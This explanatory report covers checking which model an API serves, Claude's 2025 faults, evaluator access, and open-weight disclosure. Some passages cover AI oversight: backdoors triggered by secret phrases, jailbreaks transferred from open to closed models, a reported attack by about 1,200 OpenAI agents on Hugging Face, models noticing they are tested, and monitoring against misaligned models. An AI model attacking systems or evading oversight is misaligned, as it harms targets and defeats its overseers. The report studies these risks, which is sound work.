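| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text comparison by Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |

The logprob test could detect a single step of fine-tuning or the deletion of a thousandth of the weights. The text comparison became reliable only when about half the weights had been deleted. All three tests had difficulty detecting fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The yearly costs are based on one request per prompt each hour, so a full test has to combine many hours of results.

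Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 live endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure averaged about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the others. No provider confirmed a specific change. Nebius, a hosting company, said it made changes regularly but would not give details, and xAI did not reply. The results do not cover Claude, which lacks logprobs.

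A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the "x" request and send it to the old model. But customers might still notice inconsistencies elsewhere, and getting caught would probably do more damage than admitting the change.

### Tests for endpoints without logprobs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, came close to that sensitivity using text alone. They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied, and set the temperature as low as possible. If the two tokens have equal logits, each appears half the time. If a tiny change to the model then raises one logit by 0.05, that token's share rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to over 99% at 0.01.

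In the same kind of benchmark, this method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Over 23 days, they monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection and detected eight lasting changes. One occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion, according to the company's public changelog.

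The method is poorly suited to the newest flagship models because several of them don't accept a custom temperature. The tester also can't see the first token a model generates if the provider hides the reasoning that precedes the answer.

The test by Fang and colleagues uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows, and it doesn't depend on a low temperature. On these questions, a model often repeats the same answer even when it is wrong, while other models give different answers. In an experiment with four models, the genuine model repeated its recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, and the others matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

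The tester measures how often the genuine model disagrees with itself, then flags a suspect endpoint that disagrees significantly more often. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with itself on 4.3% of questions, while an endpoint one reseller sold under that name disagreed on 47.9%.

Across 16 commercial endpoints, the test caught all 155 swaps that could plausibly save a reseller money or trouble and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. Another 28 checks in September 2026 also produced none, but with only 44 checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. Once the tester has prepared the questions, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

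Fang and colleagues also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, six of them sold as Claude. A reseller can make detection harder by swapping the model for only some requests. For the test to catch this 95% of the time, the reseller had to swap the model for at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models involved.

The test tolerates differences in temperature and added instructions. Under six such setups, it caught all 60 swaps and raised no false alarms in 30 checks of genuine models, whereas the text comparison by Gao and colleagues flagged 29 of the 30. Those 29 are false alarms only if the customer wants to know which model is running, because added instructions change the answers and Gao and colleagues designed their test to detect any such change. The more tolerant test would probably miss a lightly quantized copy of the right model.

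In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use an even simpler test. They repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. They tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four models they analysed in most detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests, which cost less than five cents. But for some models, even a minor change in settings made the test wrongly flag a genuine model.

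### Why a genuine copy matters

A customer can detect changes over time by saving answers now and comparing them with later ones. To establish which model is running, the customer needs a genuine copy for comparison. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run them.

Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, checks other companies that host them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own API. It measures whether the model calls software tools in the same cases and whether it formats those calls correctly. On the first measure, Moonshot's API averaged 84% when compared with itself, so the company set the pass mark at 80%. In November 2025, 10 of the 12 outside hosts of one Kimi K2 version passed, while Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. Even among the hosts that passed, the share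 of correctly formatted tool calls ranged from 72% to 100%.

A host can score low even when it serves the genuine model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran the genuine Kimi K2 weights with the vLLM software and at first got only 218 valid tool requests, against 1,286 from Moonshot's API, mainly because the software left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Fixing this and other formatting errors raised the number to about 1,000. The developer could find the fault because both the weights and the software were public.

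Moonshot AI has since added image, mathematics and coding tests. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many odd benchmark scores to incorrect sampling settings and estimates that the full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

No outsider can do the same for GPT-6 Astra or Claude. Tests of resellers treat the developer's own API as genuine because testers have nothing to check it against. If a developer had served a quantized model since launch, a reseller serving the same quantized model would pass.

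### Three faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

| Fault | Began | Anthropic's fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | From 4 September | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer texts |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Stray tokens appeared, such as Thai characters in English answers |
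| Token selection | 25–26 August | 4–12 September | The software sometimes dropped the most likely token |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers while using Anthropic's programming tool. Some were affected repeatedly because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

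Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, the company announced on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

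An outsider's text-only test would almost certainly have missed the routing fault at first, because only about two of 250 test requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and those servers still ran Claude. Logprobs might have helped reveal the token-selection fault, for example if a token that had been almost certain suddenly disappeared from the answers. But a check that sent one request an hour would have encountered the original routing fault only about once every five days.

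Amazon and Google also sold Claude, so outsiders could compare their services with Anthropic's. The routing fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's service, and the other two faults did not affect either company's service. In late August, a tester could have compared a large sample of answers from Anthropic's API with answers from Google's. A clear difference would have suggested a problem with Anthropic's servers, but would not have shown the cause.

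Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers could partly test this by comparing answers from busy and quiet hours, though a test based only on the text of the answers could miss a small reduction.

### Signed answers and proofs

Providers can name the model that ran in each response, as Anthropic does when it passes a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but customers still have to trust the label. 商傳媒 reports calls for secure hardware to sign a statement with each answer. The statement would list the model, its numerical precision, and codes called *hashes*, computed from the weights and hidden instructions. Changing even one weight would change the hash. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have already evaluated secure hardware for this purpose.

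The customer also needs to know the correct hash. Anyone can calculate it for an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model would have to publish it or give it to an auditor. A matching hash would show that the weights had not changed, without revealing them. Checking the hash would not have exposed the Claude faults, because they came from the routing, server settings and token-selection software, not the weights.

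Cryptographic proofs could show, without secure hardware, that a particular model produced an answer, but they have been far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. They also describe TOPLOC, a method that needs much less computation, but it requires the provider's cooperation, as the others do.

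Returning logprobs would be simpler and would also let outsiders check the mathematical signature in each model's outputs. To let outsiders detect changes, a provider could return logprobs for only the first token of one fixed prompt, which would be almost useless for distillation. A dishonest provider could still handle that prompt differently from others.

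## Do outside evaluators get deeper access than the public?

Labs have given a few selected evaluators unreleased models, models with some safeguards switched off, raw reasoning traces and confidential reports, none of which ordinary customers can get. But labs almost never hand over the weights, and they usually keep some control over what the evaluators publish. Academics who apply to the labs' public programmes mostly get free use of the same API as everyone else.

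### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send a model questions will miss serious problems. The paper distinguishes five kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's output for any input | Run test questions and search for prompts that make the model fail |
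| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Use the probabilities to guide that search |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy it | Study its internal values and fine-tune it |
| White-box | The weights | The same, with a copy of the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Check how the developer built and tested the model |

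A tester can prove that a model sometimes fails by finding one example, but can't prove by asking questions that it never fails. A model that fails on 3 in 10,000 typical prompts still has a 5% chance of answering 10,000 of them without a failure (0.9997^10,000). In a service with a million requests a day, that model would fail about 300 times a day. The test results also apply only to prompts like the ones tested. If someone has trained the model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, ordinary test questions will almost certainly not contain that phrase.

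Token probabilities help testers somewhat, because they show how close a model came to complying with a request it refused, which its text doesn't show. A tester can therefore see whether a change to the prompt has weakened the refusal.

With the weights, a tester can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output, instead of finding out by trial and error. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which can bring back dangerous abilities that safety training only suppressed. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by searching on an open-weight model, then reused those attacks on the closed ones. Testers without a closed model's weights can do the same, though an attack developed on one model may fail on another.

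A model's internal values could in principle support stronger conclusions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters conservative and liberal users by agreeing with them. Example conversations can never rule this out, but if the model's internal values contained no information about a user's politics, the model could not adapt its answers to them. In practice, a large model will nearly always retain some information about what a user has just written, so this test would seldom rule out flattery. Casper and colleagues accept that methods for interpreting internal values are imperfect and that thoroughly analyzing a large model remains an unsolved problem.

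Documents and help from staff can guide an auditor's search and save time. An auditor who learns that the people rating a model's answers came from an unrepresentative group knows which biases to look for. Internal test results show what the developer has already checked. The developer's fine-tuning code can save the auditor weeks or months of work.

### The case for limited access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. Such testing works with any model design, shows how the system behaves in use, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. Google went further when lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such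 as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Casper and colleagues also think the weights can stay on the developer's servers, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They suggest special APIs for auditors, or secure rooms at the company. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities, and to financial auditors, who work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules.

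An evaluator who tests a closed model through its API normally has to reveal the test questions to the developer, who could then train on them. In a 2026 pilot on Gemini, the auditing organisation AVERI, the privacy group OpenMined and Google used secure hardware to keep the questions from Google and the model from the evaluators. The evaluators still saw only the model's outputs. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that they also had to trust Google for part of the process, and that the pilot could not verify everything.

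The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. An evaluator can show that a model is able to hack a network by letting it try, but would need far more access to show that the model has no hidden tendency to sabotage its users.

### The UK's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run the clearest recent test of the first kind. OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November 2026, the week before launch. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't reflect what the public versions would do.

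AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

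Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78%, with 95% confidence. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the rate against a well-defended company could be much lower.

A customer probably could not repeat this test, because the safeguards would block it. AISI needed to run the model without its usual restrictions, but it did not need weights or logprobs. It published its methods and results in a technical report that supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI could review the report or cut material from it before publication.

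### METR's access

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, has worked with the labs on a wider range of questions. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI provided raw reasoning traces and answered questions about the model. In some traces, GPT-5 wrote that it was probably being tested, which a customer who sees only summaries could miss. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR (2025).

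Anthropic began sharing confidential risk assessments the same year. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the full draft and the redacted version, so it could judge whether the removed passages mattered.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning traces. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the resulting pilot study, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside a lab could escape its control. OpenAI gave outside investigators access to its records again that summer, after about 1,200 of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that three investigators working with METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

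Who controlled publication varied from case to case.

| METR's work | What METR saw that the public did not | The lab's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Reasoning traces, answers from staff | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI could redact; METR said nothing important to its conclusions was cut |
| Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto; it did neither |
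| Anthropic's use of AI in research, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Access to documents has exposed mistakes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The review drew on five passages missing from the public version of the report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crude to show much about the overall risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence,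 including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research.

### The October 2026 review

METR reached a similar verdict on a harder question in October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, partly because the models were unlikely to be able to do serious harm without detection. It also argued that Anthropic's experience and tests made severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe.

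Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

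That last doubt makes a reassuring result much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose one model in ten is dangerously misaligned, and an assessment clears 95% of the safe ones. If it also wrongly clears 5% of the dangerous ones, a model that passes has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. That chance rises to 6.6%, not much below the original 10%, if the assessment wrongly clears 60% of them. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether an assessment would have given a different result for a dangerous model.

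An argument based on limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly. METR's agreement covered only Anthropic's models as of July. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the review is not evidence that those models are safe.

METR based some of its criticism on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without seeing the examples, readers can't judge how much weaker it looked to METR or whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion.

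The reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they checked the company's reasoning but not its underlying data. If Anthropic had left a serious incident out of the internal version too, the reviewers could not have found it.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR said that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's check of the text, apart from small improvements to wording and method. The publication of such a critical review is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to protect its reputation. But a lab with a veto can block the worst reviews, so a series of mild published reviews may not be representative.

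METR had much more access for the two documents it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The private report also sounded less certain than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it said that a factor of more than 2 seemed plausible, though its central estimate was slightly lower and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Such an estimate is far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was accurate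 but misleadingly confident.

In the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

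### Evaluators inside the labs

The November study followed a proposal that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in September 2026. He proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

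Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to see that information and publish their reasoning. On 15 October it announced that it had started to do this with METR. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture.

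Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can still require them to remove certain sensitive information. Removing the veto improves on the terms of the October review, but the heavy redactions in November show that a lab can still withhold a lot without one.

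Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed requiring such arrangements by law. Leading labs would have to accept evaluators on their premises, assess their own risks and submit to outside testing, and the government could block risky training.

A legal duty would answer one objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), that under the September plan Anthropic could revoke METR's access whenever it liked. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have legal powers. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. A law would not remove those ties unless it also set rules on conflicts of interest, as the law does for financial auditors.

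Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. AI evaluators often have to make a judgement, whereas financial auditors can check accounts against agreed rules. Other researchers can't test or improve on that judgement if the evidence stays secret.

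### Programmes for academic researchers

Academics get much less access than METR or AISI. In early 2024 Casper and colleagues described OpenAI's Red-Teaming Network, which recruited outside experts to look for harmful behaviour, and its Preparedness Challenge, which invited ideas about how people might misuse its models. As far as the public knew, participants in such programmes could only query the models and read limited documentation such as model cards.

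OpenAI's current Researcher Access Program offers only credits for its public models, and Anthropic and Google have run similar programmes for their ordinary APIs. Credits lower the cost of repeated sampling but do not give researchers access to anything that a provider withholds from paying customers, such as logprobs for Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

There is no public sign that any of the three companies gives academics the weights of a current flagship model, or even lets them query a base version, although OpenAI has previously granted access to the GPT-4 base model. The EU's regulators can demand a model's architecture and training details, but academics can't.

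## Are Chinese open-weight models more open?

Several Chinese companies let anyone download models that come close to the best American ones, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their flagship models on their own servers. The Chinese companies also describe the size and design of these models in detail. They disclose much less about the training data, and DeepSeek's newest technical report contains less about the cost of training than its 2024 report. Openness also varies within each country, since Alibaba's newest flagship is closed and several American companies publish weights.

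### What each company releases

The table compares recent Chinese flagships with the latest GPT, Claude and Gemini models. "Unconfirmed" means the sources used here do not settle the question.

| Model | Released | Weights and licence | Parameters (total / active) | Pretraining tokens | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | Yes, MIT | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 33 trillion | From the weights |
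| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Sept 2026 | Yes, MIT | 552 billion / 16 billion | 45 trillion | From the weights |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Jul 2026 | Yes, Moonshot's own licence | 2.8 trillion / unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | From the weights |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Aug 2026 | Yes, licence unconfirmed | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | Unconfirmed | From the weights |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | Nov 2026 | No | 2.4 trillion / 71 billion | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
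| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | No | Not disclosed | "More than 10 trillion" | Probably not |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | No | Not disclosed | Unconfirmed | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2026 | No | Not disclosed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

DeepSeek's figures come from its technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The MIT licence lets people use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 are narrower. In *Kimi K3开放日*, a statement carried by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), Moonshot allows free use for internal research and in products for end users, and refers people with other plans to the licence. That wording suggests extra conditions for companies that want to sell access to the model itself.

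Moonshot has since updated K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the new version was available for download, about two weeks after its launch.

Z.ai and MiniMax also publish weights, but less is certain about their newest models. DeepSeek lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 among its open rivals and describes it as much larger than V4.1-Flash. MiniMax released the weights of M2, a 230-billion-parameter model, in October 2025. The size and terms of its current flagship are unconfirmed.

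Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max and sells the model only through its own services, but it published the total and active parameter counts, which no leading American company does for its flagship. Only one earlier model in the Max line was open, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships". Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with public weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. Alibaba therefore withheld the weights of its strongest models until August 2026, and did so again three months later with Qwen4-Max.

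The newest releases may not all include the base model, which researchers need to compare a model before and after post-training. DeepSeek published the base version of V3 in 2024, and Moonshot published one for Kimi K2 in 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether they did the same for V4.1-Flash and K3.

Chinese companies' own APIs can be as restrictive as American ones. According to DeepSeek's 2025 documentation, its API returned logprobs for up to 20 alternatives per token from its chat model, but requesting them from its reasoning model produced an error. OpenAI also provided logprobs for chat models but not for reasoning models. However, DeepSeek's customers could get the logprobs by running the weights themselves or paying another company to run them.

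### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 became famous for disclosing the model's training cost, which companies rarely do. It reported that the full training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many news reports treated it as the total cost of creating the model.

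| | DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Sept 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup table |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing |
| Layers and hidden dimension | 61 and 7,168 | 40 and 5,120 |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Chip hours | 2.788 million | None in the account of pretraining |
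| Training data | By category | By category, with the ratio of text to multimodal data |
| Teacher models | R1, DeepSeek's own reasoning model | More than 40, unnamed |

Readers could check whether the V3 figure was plausible. At six operations per active parameter per token, training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek attributed 2.664 million of the chip hours to pretraining, so each chip would have performed about 340 trillion useful operations a second. That is roughly a third of an H800's maximum at 16-bit precision, a normal rate for a large training run. The figures are consistent with each other, although a company could have invented consistent figures.

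The same rule gives about 4.3 × 10^24 operations for V4.1-Flash and 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro. If DeepSeek had trained V4.1-Flash on H800s at V3's efficiency, pretraining would have taken about 3.5 million chip hours. But DeepSeek does not say how long pretraining took, and the estimate leaves out post-training, which has grown. During training, V4.1-Flash practised tasks on millions of simulated computers running at once.

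In other respects the newer report is very detailed. DeepSeek gives the learning rate at each stage of training and the number of tokens processed between updates (100.6 million). *DeepSeek-V4* also describes sudden jumps in the training error and two remedies, though DeepSeek admits it does not fully understand why they work. Rival developers can use this information directly. OpenAI withholds such details for GPT-6 Astra.

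DeepSeek discloses much less about its training data. It trained V4.1-Flash on seven text-only tokens for every multimodal one, so about 39 trillion of the 45 trillion tokens were text-only. It mentions web pages, PDFs, code from public repositories and tasks based on employees' work, and names Common Crawl as a source for its image crawler. It does not list the websites or books, or publish the dataset. NVIDIA, which hosts an earlier version of V4-Flash, lists that version's data collection method as "Undisclosed".

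### What the files can confirm

The configuration file and the weights let outsiders check the model's size exactly. In V4.1-Flash, each expert consists of three matrices of 5,120 × 2,304 weights, or 35.4 million in total. Every layer has 384 experts to choose from and one that all tokens use:

40 layers × 385 experts × 35.4 million = 545 billion weights

Attention and other components account for the remaining 7 billion of the 552 billion. Each token uses seven experts per layer, which together have 9.9 billion weights. Adding the other components gives roughly the 16 billion active parameters that DeepSeek reports.

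Such files also show how little an outsider could learn by measuring the hidden dimension through an API. *DeepSeek V4*, an unsigned website that compares the company's models, reports that V4-Pro has the same hidden dimension and the same number of layers and attention heads as V3. Its additional parameters come from more and wider experts. The API measurement would return 7,168 for both models, although V4-Pro is 2.4 times as large.

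Outside researchers can calculate how much memory an open-weight model needs to store information about a text, which no customer could do for Claude. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design, uses Kimi K3's configuration file to count 93 layers, of which only 24 store information about every earlier token. Each of these 24 layers keeps 512 numbers per token, at two bytes each, so a text of a million tokens needs about 24.6 gigabytes.

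| Claim about the model | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters, layers and experts | Confirm it exactly |
| Behaviour on a given prompt | Repeat it, with the same software and settings |
| Probability of any token or passage | Calculate it |
| Benchmark scores | Rerun the tests, if the tests are public |
| Number of training tokens | Take it on trust |
| Chip hours and cost | Check whether the figures are plausible |
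| Sources and filtering of the data | Look for hints in the model's answers |
| Use of other companies' models | Look for hints in the model's answers |

Even when anyone can rerun a benchmark, the score can depend on the agent program used with the model. V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, when DeepSeek ran it with one agent program and 65.5% with another. An outsider could therefore get a score almost nine points below the headline figure even if neither side made a mistake.

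DeepSeek's claims about its use of other models' outputs are the hardest to check, and US companies and agencies accuse it of distilling US models. DeepSeek (2026) entered "N/A" under model dependencies in the V4 model card. In the V4.1-Flash report, it says it removed low-value machine-written text from the training data, including "outputs from less capable models". That statement doesn't cover what it did with outputs from more capable models.

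DeepSeek can't have used a closed American model directly in the last stage of V4.1-Flash's training. In that stage, V4.1-Flash learned from its 40-odd teachers' probabilities for the entire vocabulary. No leading US company's API returns these, so DeepSeek must have been able to run the teachers itself. But the teachers could have learned from Claude's or GPT's text at an earlier stage, and examining the weights wouldn't establish whether they did.

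DeepSeek also had trouble measuring its American rivals. It tested how well its base models predicted internal documents and code, which requires logprobs for supplied text. It compared V4.1-Flash only with earlier DeepSeek models because, it said, such tests are "impossible through model APIs". Outsiders cannot repeat DeepSeek's comparison because the documents are private, but they can run the same kind of test on any base model they can download.

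### The Transparency Index

DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and Alibaba scored 26. Both scored lower than OpenAI (35), Google (41) and Anthropic (46), none of which had released the weights of the model assessed.

Releasing weights helps with only a few of the Index's indicators, such as size and architecture, which helps explain the result. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the six companies that scored nothing for information about the model. But 20 indicators cover the acquisition, processing and properties of training data, and nine cover compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* identifies training data and compute as among the areas where companies disclose least.

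No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and only IBM satisfied six other indicators, so DeepSeek and Alibaba missed at least seven. According to Stanford CRFM, companies outside the United States also tended to lose points on what happens after release, including data on how people use a model, measurements of its effects, and ways of holding the developer to account.

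The Index's five open-weight developers averaged about 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight closed ones. That lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. The other three (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta) averaged 30, below the average for closed developers.

The scores may understate what DeepSeek and Alibaba would disclose if asked. Stanford CRFM compiled the reports on both companies itself, and companies that wrote their own reports tended to score higher. The scores also cover DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, both from 2025. The V4 reports might gain points for architecture, but probably few for their brief descriptions of the data.

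### Fully open models and American open weights

Some developers publish nearly everything about their models. Ai2 does this with OLMo. A group of Swiss universities and a national computing centre did the same in September 2025 with Apertus, which comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the code that rebuilds its 15-trillion-token training set, which excludes websites that had opted out of AI crawling.

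With such a release, a researcher who suspects that a model has seen a benchmark can search the training data for the questions. Ai2 also offers a tool that finds passages in OLMo's training data that match the model's answers word for word. For Kimi K3, the researcher can calculate the probability of each question but must rely on the membership tests that often did little better than chance.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models from a Japanese project whose training outsiders can check in detail, because the developers published the complete training configurations. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, trained on 6.3 trillion tokens over 1.5 million steps in its first phase, or 4.2 million tokens per step. Anyone can compare that figure with the batch size in the configuration.

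These models are much smaller than the Chinese flagships. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models as open source, and the largest has 379 billion parameters, about a seventh of Kimi K3's size. A researcher who wants to study a model near the frontier will often have to accept that its training data is hidden.

American companies also release weights without full training details. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. OpenAI's model card gave the number of layers and said training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. But OpenAI did not release the data or a base version, and said only that the training text amounted to trillions of tokens.

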